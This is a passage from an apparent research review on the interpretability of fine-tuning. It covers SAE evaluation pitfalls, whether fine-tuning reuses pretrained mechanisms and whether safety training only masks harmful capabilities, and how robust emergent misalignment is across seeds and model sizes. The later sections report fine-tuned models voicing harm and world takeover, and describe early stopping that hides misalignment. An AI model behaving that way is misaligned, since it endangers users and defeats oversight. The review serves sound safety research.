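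SAEs can be misleading in the same way. Researchers often judge an SAE by having one language model describe each feature and scoring how well another predicts from the description where the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and, in many settings, got scores similar to those for trained models. This is probably because even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Gerasimov's team also found similar scores for a random GPT-2, but few features recurred when they retrained the SAE with different seeds, which revealed a problem that the descriptions had hidden.

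In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, but made the SAE dictionary partly random. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts such as sentiment with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72).

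However, a vector can turn by 37° and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, so these dictionaries had learned something. When the researchers froze the vectors, one type of SAE explained only 58% of the variance instead of 85%. The experiment shows that common scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, though Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs in general. If decoder vectors stay near their random starting directions, new starting directions will lead to different features, which may also help explain the seed results.

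In synthetic data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. BatchTopK was one of the three with low recovery, although it had been about as stable as TopK in Gerasimov's GPT-2 experiments. Stability across seeds therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

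*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative. To create one, they might randomise all the weights or just one block, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained checkpoint. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

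A random network is too weak a comparison for claims about fine-tuning. Beating it shows only that some training mattered, and that could have been pretraining. The base model and a rerun are stricter comparisons. Researchers can also test a tool on model organisms.

### Findings that survive a change of tool

Findings about the function of a set of components seem to depend less on the tool than findings about which components are in the set. Gerasimov's team found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Most of the features that one SAE finds and another misses therefore matter little to the model's general performance. But unstable features tend to be rare, so this average result could hide one that matters for a narrow behaviour, such as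 a response to a particular trigger.

Minder's two crosscoders identified different features as specific to the chat model, yet adding all the features from either one to the base activations reduced the divergence from the chat model by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first few tokens. In Méloux's experiment with the instruction-tuned Llama, one task was to continue a date range with a later year. Two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, but each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. Chen's SFT effect also appeared when random directions replaced the trained SAE features.

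However, a causal effect is not enough to show that a tool has found the right parts. Korznikov et al. tested whether SAE features could change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others alone. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.73, the fully trained ones 0.72, and those with completely frozen decoder vectors about 0.6. The evidence that subspaces recur is narrower than the evidence for causal effects, since it comes mainly from SAEs on GPT-2 and synthetic data. A fine-tuning study that finds a change in one SAE feature can make a stronger claim by ablating the subspace around it, then checking whether a second SAE gives the same subspace and the same effect on behaviour.

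## Whether fine-tuning reuses mechanisms the model already had

Probably the best-known general claim about fine-tuning is that it makes small adjustments to mechanisms from pretraining and rarely builds new ones. If this is true, safety training may hide a harmful capability without removing it, and a little further training could bring it back. The claim rests largely on three studies from 2023 and 2024. They used different models and different criteria for what counts as reuse, and none of their main results include the spread across fine-tuning seeds.

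### A wrapper around an old capability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built models whose capabilities they knew in advance. They compiled some from short programs with a tool called Tracr and trained others, with about 3 million parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar. In the central experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, with very little training on *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*.

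The model could get these right by counting *a* as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)), where C is the old capability and g is a small transformation, such as adding one, that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. To check that C was still there, they removed the neurons that most interfered with counting *a*. When the fine-tuning learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and made the new one worse. A probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's activations.

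In reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again, the model relearned to count *a* in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had previously learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When pretraining had included plenty of practice on *b*, the old skill returned in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain's team also ran a test closer to ordinary language, using 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, even on request, until 12% of its stories had one. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, 56% did, compared with 31% for a control model that also started at 12% but had never seen a twist. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from 16 stories, so this gap may be only four stories. The control's loss on stories with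 twists also stayed higher throughout, which is stronger evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept some of what it had learned about twists.

In the same study, the evidence for the wrapper account comes from fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, and the account fails in some tests on compiled models. In one compiled model, fine-tuning at the highest rate tested damaged the counting mechanism, which did not recover. Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters first, and fine-tuning disrupted the sorting step at all but the lowest rate. Compiled models have unusually sparse weights and are unstable in training, so they may break more easily than ordinary ones. Even so, whether fine-tuning preserves a mechanism evidently depends on how the fine-tuning is done.

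### The same circuit, with more heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and three public or newly trained models fine-tuned from it. The models had to track which object was in each of seven boxes. After reading "The apple is in Box F" and six similar statements, a model had to complete "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic made Llama considerably better at this, although the training data did not mention boxes.

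The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. Some of these heads detect where in the list the queried box appeared and pass that position on. Others, called value fetchers, use the position to look up the object. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of all other heads with an average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
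|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit clearly survived fine-tuning, since random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. Its score also rose from 66% to 72% or 73%, but this was less than half of the arithmetic models' 16-point gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched for these models' own circuits, they found 175 heads in each, roughly including the original 72. That is about 100 more heads, although some of the increase could come from the search, given how much circuits vary when only the prompts change.

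The additional heads did the same kinds of jobs as the old ones. When the team copied the output of the value fetchers from a fine-tuned model into the original Llama, the original's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. This shows that the two models still encode the information in compatible ways. It doesn't show that the original heads produced the whole gain, because the copied heads came from the fine-tuned model's larger circuit.

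"The same mechanism" fairly describes the algorithm, but a list of the heads in the base model's circuit would leave out more than half of the fine-tuned circuit. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave almost identical numbers, which is some evidence that the result holds across fine-tuning methods. However, all four models share one pretraining run, and Vicuna hardly improved at the task, so it provides little evidence about how improvement happens. Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to tell whether the pattern is typical.

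### How DPO makes a model less toxic

The third study looked at a capability that developers want to suppress. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has an MLP block made up of thousands of neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the residual stream and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. They then picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these promoted swear words or insults.

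Lee's team used DPO to train a model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the key vectors that activate the toxic neurons. When the team multiplied seven of those key vectors by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

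Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). To measure how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain, they ran each original model with those neurons' activations set to their average values after DPO. If lower activation of these neurons were the main cause, this should reproduce most of the effect.

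| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share explained by 256 toxic neurons | Share explained by four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons accounted for only a fraction of the effect in every model. Their share was largest in GPT-2, where Lee's team had found them, so even a careful study of that model alone would have overestimated their importance elsewhere. GPT-2 is also unusual in that about 87% of its MLP neurons have negative average activations, compared with about half in the other three models.

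The small, widely distributed changes did replicate. In all four models, value vectors before and after DPO again had a similarity of about 0.99. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose effect had become less toxic into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Together these groups contain 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. Copying their changes matches or even beats DPO, which is unsurprising because the selection leaves out the neurons whose effect DPO made more toxic.

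A second experiment is more informative because it used no activations from the DPO models. The team changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the original models by 1% each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. These small changes were enough to lower toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well.

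Lee's experiment with seven key vectors is compatible with all this. Making a few toxic neurons much more active can produce toxic text even if DPO did not reduce toxicity mainly by making toxic neurons less active. The experiment shows that the model can still produce toxic text, and this finding does not depend on how DPO suppressed that capability. Only the explanation of the suppression needed a major correction.

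Lee and colleagues noticed that the distributed changes they found look nothing like Jain's wrappers, which sit in a few neurons late in the network. They suggest that DPO spreads its changes because its objective penalises departures from the original model's predictions, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and data. Testing it would require training the same model on the same task with and without the penalty.

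### SFT and reinforcement learning compared

More recent studies ask whether reinforcement learning preserves more of the base model than SFT does. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used the same base models and mathematics data for both methods and trained all the weights. They then trained crosscoders to compare the results. For each feature they calculated

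d(tuned) / [d(base) + d(tuned)],

where d is the size of the feature's decoder vector for each model. A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that it is specific to the fine-tuned model. Most features were near 0.5 under both methods. SFT quickly added many specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning changed features more gradually and kept closer to the base.

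Shi and colleagues also looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that only it answered correctly. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them in the base model made it better. The base model's improvement is direct evidence for reuse, because it shows that the model could already use these features.

However, the crosscoders were trained with the same kind of penalty that Minder's team had shown to produce false model-specific features. SFT may well have changed activations more than reinforcement learning did, but the number of new features it created is uncertain. The two methods also used different training information, with SFT using full solutions from a stronger model and reinforcement learning using only a score for the final answer.

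*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared attention heads after training on science questions and found that SFT disrupted the original circuit more than Dr.GRPO, a variant of the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Important heads did not change noticeably more or less than unimportant ones under either method, with correlations of −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for Dr.GRPO. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that SFT changed next-token probabilities at more positions in the text than reinforcement learning did.

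*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the weights themselves and found that, in one 7-billion-parameter model, about 32% were unchanged after SFT and 82% to 87% after reinforcement learning. A low learning rate could cause some of this difference, because very small updates can disappear in rounding. The paper describes the changes as nearly full-rank, meaning that they point in almost as many independent directions as the weight matrices allow. But Chen and colleagues cite later work by Wei and colleagues that found updates close to rank one, so researchers disagree even about the basic structure of the change.

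*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made activations stronger and more varied, but that DPO did not follow this pattern. This is compatible with the other results, since a model can use existing pathways more strongly. But it means reinforcement learning changes less by some measures and not necessarily by others.

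*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) covers the widest range of recipes, with six algorithms on three model families. The choice of family matters because ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in a single objective, did much worse than the other algorithms on two of the three. On SmolLM-3B, ORPO's average benchmark score was 4.70, and all six algorithms scored between 4.59 and 4.94. On Llama-3.2-3B, ORPO scored 2.12 while the other five scored 6.23 to 6.62, and on Qwen3-4B it scored 5.41 while the others scored at least 7.28. Better settings might have fixed this, but anyone comparing the internals of the Llama models would partly be comparing successfully trained models with one whose training failed.

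| Study | Models | Trained models compared | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B | One SFT and one RL model per base | RL keeps features closer to the base |
| *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | One SFT and one RL model | RL preserves more of the circuit |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | One SFT and one RL model | RL changes predictions at fewer positions |
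| *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* | Several, including Eurus-2-7B | Checkpoints before and after each stage | RL leaves more weights unchanged |
| *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* | Public models | One checkpoint per model | RL makes activations stronger and more varied |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | SmolLM-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B | One model per algorithm and base | Effect of the algorithm depends on the base |

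Four of these studies compare SFT with reinforcement learning directly, and their results agree. Agreement across features, heads, predictions and weights is stronger evidence than any one study. But the results for features, heads and predictions all come from Qwen models, and comparisons of single models don't show how much the seed matters. In Chen's small Qwen runs, the effect of SFT was distinguishable from variation between reruns, while the effect of GRPO was not. This is consistent with the four studies but doesn't extend their findings to another model family.

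Reinforcement learning can outperform SFT for different reasons, even in two Qwen models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Shi's reinforcement-learning models beat the SFT models by 31 points for Qwen3-4B and 46 points for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-4B, the base and SFT models both scored about 20%, no better than guessing, and reinforcement learning improved the score to 50.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap came from forgetting during SFT, which lowered the score from the base model's 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

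### When random rewards help

Qwen models also respond unusually to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by about 21 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

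A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement from training on it must come from something the model could already do. Shao's team noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, even though it can't run the code, and that these answers are more often right. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The team traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping is biased towards answers the model already prefers, so training on random rewards can strengthen existing habits, but this doesn't help a model whose habits are less useful.

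*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word more than half the time, while Llama-3.1-8B rarely could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a reliable improvement. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one training draws out something already in the model, though recalling memorised answers is a much less interesting kind of reuse than strengthening a way of reasoning.

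The main lesson for interpretability is to use controls. If researchers find that some features become more active after reinforcement learning on Qwen, they might conclude that the model learned to use them from the reward. A run with random rewards would show whether the same features change anyway. Repeating the experiment on Llama or OLMo would show whether the finding depends on behavior specific to Qwen.

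### How much of the reuse claim holds up

The best-supported claim is that fine-tuning often leaves old capabilities available. The evidence comes from SFT on small models and DPO on GPT-2, and the tiny weight changes that make the claim plausible also appear in three other model families. Results from training Qwen with random rewards also support it. These studies use different training recipes and tests, so a single unlucky seed is unlikely to explain them all. The claim does not always hold, since a high learning rate was enough to destroy the old mechanism in Jain's compiled models.

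There is less evidence that fine-tuned models keep using the same components. Prakash's circuit comes from one base model and one task, and more than half of the heads in the arithmetic models' circuits were not in the base model's circuit. In Chen's causal test on Qwen, the features that gained connections during SFT had already mattered in the base model. This is consistent with reuse, but the test covered only one layer. Proposals about exactly which components fine-tuning changes have held up least well, since toxic neurons explained as little as 2.5% of DPO's effect in another model.

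All of these studies also started from models that already had some relevant ability. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-7B tracked the boxes correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), that base models already contain the mechanisms that reasoning models learn to use. It would be surprising if fine-tuning under these conditions did not reuse existing mechanisms. The studies provide much less evidence about fine-tuning that is long and intensive, or that teaches a skill for which the base model has no useful starting point.

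## Emergent misalignment across seeds, sizes and families

Emergent misalignment may appear with one seed and not another, or only in some model families. An explanation of its mechanism can apply only to the models that show it.

### The original result

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world. A copy they trained on secure code did not.

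That study's best-known figure, that 20% of the answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that the team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. The eight questions are good evidence that the effect exists, but they overstate how common it is. They are also a poor test of replication, because another model might give misaligned answers to different questions.

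### GPT-4o and 12 open models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They used rank-32 LoRA to train one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. They did this with two seeds for all but one of the open models.

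Their main test has 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception and power-seeking. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship, while the insecure copy went after the person with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The size of the effect is

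Δ = average score of the secure copy − average score of the insecure copy.

This subtraction removes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general. Schreiber and Goldstein called the effect consistent if Δ was significantly above zero (p < 0.05) with both seeds.

The result replicated in GPT-4o. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure copy's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure copy's. The insecure copy's rate is well below the original 20%, but the difference between the copies is clear. The insecure copy's average alignment score was about 12 points out of 100 lower than the secure copy's on the eight questions and 6.5 points lower on the 48. The gap narrowed because the secure copy's score fell from 95.7 on the eight questions to 89.9 on the 48, while the insecure copy's barely changed (84.1 and 83.4). The choice of questions can therefore change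 the result by changing only the control model's score.

Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met the standard for a consistent effect.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < .001) | +4.42 (p < .001) | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < .001) | +1.21 (p < .001) | Both |
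| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = .051) | +2.06 (p < .001) | One |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = .205) | +2.29 (p = .010) | One |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = .192) | +1.00 (p < .001) | One |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 (p = .732) | +0.35 (p = .299) | None |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 (p = .289) | +0.24 (p = .376) | None |
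| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (p = .151) | −0.48 (p = .653) | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 (p = .287) | +0.18 (p = .387) | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 (p = .853) | Missing | None |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 (p = .274) | +0.28 (p = .265) | None |

### Whether the seeds really disagree

Schreiber and Goldstein describe Llama-3.1-70B as inconsistent because one seed reached significance and the other just missed it. But the two results may not differ significantly from each other. Finding out whether the seeds disagree requires testing the difference between them, 2.06 − 0.99 = 1.07.

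A p-value of .051 implies a standard error of about 0.51 for the first seed. If the estimate for the second seed is about as precise, the standard error of the difference is 0.51 × √2, or 0.72, and

z = 1.07 / 0.72 ≈ 1.5,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. These numbers therefore don't show that the seeds differ. Taken together, they are good evidence of misalignment, since the average of 1.5 is about four standard errors above zero. It is also higher than Qwen3-235B's average of 1.1. With the first seed, the two models had almost the same effect, +0.99 and +1.02, and only Qwen's counted because its scores were less noisy.

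The same calculation for the other two "inconsistent" models gives p-values of about 0.5 and 0.07. Combining the two seeds raises the number of open models that show the effect from two of 12 to five. Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that the effect is far from universal still holds, but their figure of 17% is low partly because they required the effect to appear in two separate tests.

The best evidence that seeds matter comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which shows no effect by the study's definition. It became slightly more misaligned with one seed and slightly less with the other, and the difference between the seeds has a p-value of about 0.005. With 11 pairs of seeds compared, this could still be partly luck. The largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, is in DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the clearest effect.

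The models with no significant effect differ in how large an effect their results rule out. Both runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rule out an effect much above 0.6. The second run of GPT-OSS-20B is too noisy to rule out an effect of 1.6, which is larger than either effect measured for Qwen3-235B.

All these p-values are probably too low, because the tests appear to treat three completions of the same sentence as independent. The tests also account only for noise from the sentences and sampled completions. They can show that one insecure copy is worse than its secure counterpart, but two seeds give very little information about how much the effect varies across seeds.

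### Size and family

Larger models tended to show larger effects. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, Δ correlated with parameter count at 0.67 (p = 0.012). The correlation was 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of code. They describe size as the main predictor of susceptibility and suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters.

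But size and family vary together in this sample. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, and no Llama or GPT-OSS model has more than 120 billion. GPT-4o is the only model from its family, and its size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. Only Qwen has models on both sides of the supposed threshold. The average effects in its instruction-tuned models were 0.0 at 4 billion parameters, 0.3 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. This fits a size effect but rests on one model per size. In Llama, the effect grew with size in the base models but not in the instruction-tuned ones.

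Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the average effects in the table correlate with size at about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The overall correlation therefore depends heavily on four large models, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4o's effect on the same test, 13.4 points out of 100 and 2.38 out of 10, and does not reconcile them. The researchers set learning rates separately for each model using rules of thumb about scale, which further complicates the comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest effects, or differences between families, could be driving the correlation.

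The experiments with medical data cannot settle this because they used the same open models. They are evidence against a size threshold, though, since all 12 models became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. If size matters here, it affects how strong the misalignment is, not whether it occurs. However, part of the effect may come directly from the training, because a model taught to give reckless medical advice will do badly on sentences about safety and harm.

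Earlier studies that Schreiber and Goldstein cite also disagree about the effect of model size. Chua and colleagues found about 42% misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after medical fine-tuning, compared with 0% to 9% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Dickson and colleagues compared models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07).

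### Misalignment late in training

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training. In each of the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps. They conclude that misalignment comes from training a model for too long after it has learned the task, and that stopping early can prevent it.

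The order of events is plausible, especially in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose alignment scores fell sharply after step 8. But a non-significant difference does not show that a checkpoint is safe. If it did, the first Llama-3.1-70B run would count as safe even at the end of training, when its effect was 0.99. Choosing the last checkpoint that passes, out of about eight, also makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by luck.

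A further test used system prompts (standing instructions to the model) designed to bring out misalignment. Under prompts with malicious or insecure-coding cues, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's answers were misaligned, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the secure copy's 21% to 27%. Early stopping seems to have hidden misalignment in Qwen more than it prevented it. It worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1, where 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned under a prompt to be evil, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained model.

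With the medical data, misalignment appeared much earlier, and early stopping could not prevent it without giving up much of the training. OpenAI does not provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This reduced the effect from 2.38 to 0.56 and kept nearly 98% of task performance.

### Strong effects in much smaller models

Other researchers find high rates of emergent misalignment in models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026). Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, using one seed (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent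 and Subliminal Misalignment*, 2026). Li, Dai and colleagues used Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026).

| Study | Model | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Insecure code | 240 sentences | Δ of about 0.2, not significant |
| Askin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful advice and related tasks | 12 kinds of prompt | 52% misaligned on average |
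| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Bad advice | 168 prompts | 27–35% misaligned |
| Haseeb and Tahir | The same three fine-tuned models | Bad advice | 9 prompts | 39–51% misaligned |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice | Original 8 questions | 4.5% misaligned |

The first two rows concern the same Llama model, so neither size nor family can explain why it was unaffected in one study and badly misaligned in the other. The training data probably account for much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical runs support this, because changing the data was enough to raise the number of affected open models from a minority to all 12. Li's team found that changing only the format, by rewriting the same content as code or as advice, also changed the rate of misalignment considerably.

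Less obvious features of the data, such as answer length, can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with risky financial advice, then retrained it on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to cure it, and further training on risky advice no longer had any effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

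Training length may also contribute. All these studies used between about 4,000 and 7,000 examples, but Schreiber and Goldstein processed theirs in large batches, so each open model received only 43 updates. Haseeb and Tahir's models received 337 to 397, and some of Li's went through the data three times. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining training prevented misalignment at first, but that the misalignment eventually returned when training continued. If misalignment comes late, a small model trained on insecure code might need more than 43 updates to show it. Li's team did find harmful answers after training all the weights of four 27- to 32-billion-parameter models on insecure code, but had no copies trained on secure code for comparison.

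Haseeb and Tahir's results show the effect of the prompts most clearly, because the models and scoring rule stayed the same. Their nine prompts came from a collection in which every prompt had already drawn a misaligned answer from the medical model. This selection, much like that of the original eight questions, raised the rates by 12 to 16 percentage points. In GPT-4o, the gap between the secure and insecure copies was 32 points on "What is your wish?" and only 2 on a question about being tired of one's husband. Askin's team had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer, and prompts with more room generally produced more misalignment.

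Even the exact wording of a question can matter. Li's team added random tokens to the end of the original eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average harmfulness score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Researchers who ask each question in only one form could easily mistake this variation for a difference between seeds.

### How the scoring rule changes the rate

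Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above some minimum for coherence. They set a minimum because a judge may mark nonsense as misaligned. Without one, the reported misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Haseeb and Tahir set the minimum at 70, and Askin's team set it at 50. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also excludes answers that consist of code, which models trained on insecure code sometimes give to ordinary questions.

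Including incoherent answers in the total can lower the misalignment rate. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) fine-tuned a model on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences and sampled 1,200 answers to the original eight questions. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. The paper reports a rate of 5.9%, which is 54 out of 918. Out of all 1,200 answers, the rate would be 4.5%.

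Both figures are about as high as the 4.0% that the same paper quotes from earlier work on deliberately misaligned code. Without a harmless control, a rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of misalignment. The same is true of the 4.5% rate in Li's Olmo model, which the team later used to study misalignment in the model's internals.

Schreiber and Goldstein average the scores instead of applying a fixed cutoff, but this difference in method explains little of the disagreement. When they counted the share of low-scoring completions instead, all 23 combinations of model and seed kept the same classification. The choice of judge could matter more. On 100 completions, the scores from two judge models differed by an average of 2.3 points out of 10, which is larger than the effect in most of the models. Δ would not change if a judge lowered the scores of both copies by the same amount,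 but the researchers did not rescore all the models with a second judge to check whether Δ stayed the same.

### Learning schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different learning-rate schedule could let a model learn the same narrow data while becoming less broadly misaligned. The schedule sets how large the updates are at each stage of training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it.

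They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower loss on the training data but gave less harmful answers to questions outside it. The largest difference in harmfulness within such a pair, on a scale of 0 to 100, depended mainly on how many questions they asked.

| Number of questions | General user questions | Questions designed to test harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
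| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 or 320 | 4.1 (200 questions) | 2.1 (320 questions) |

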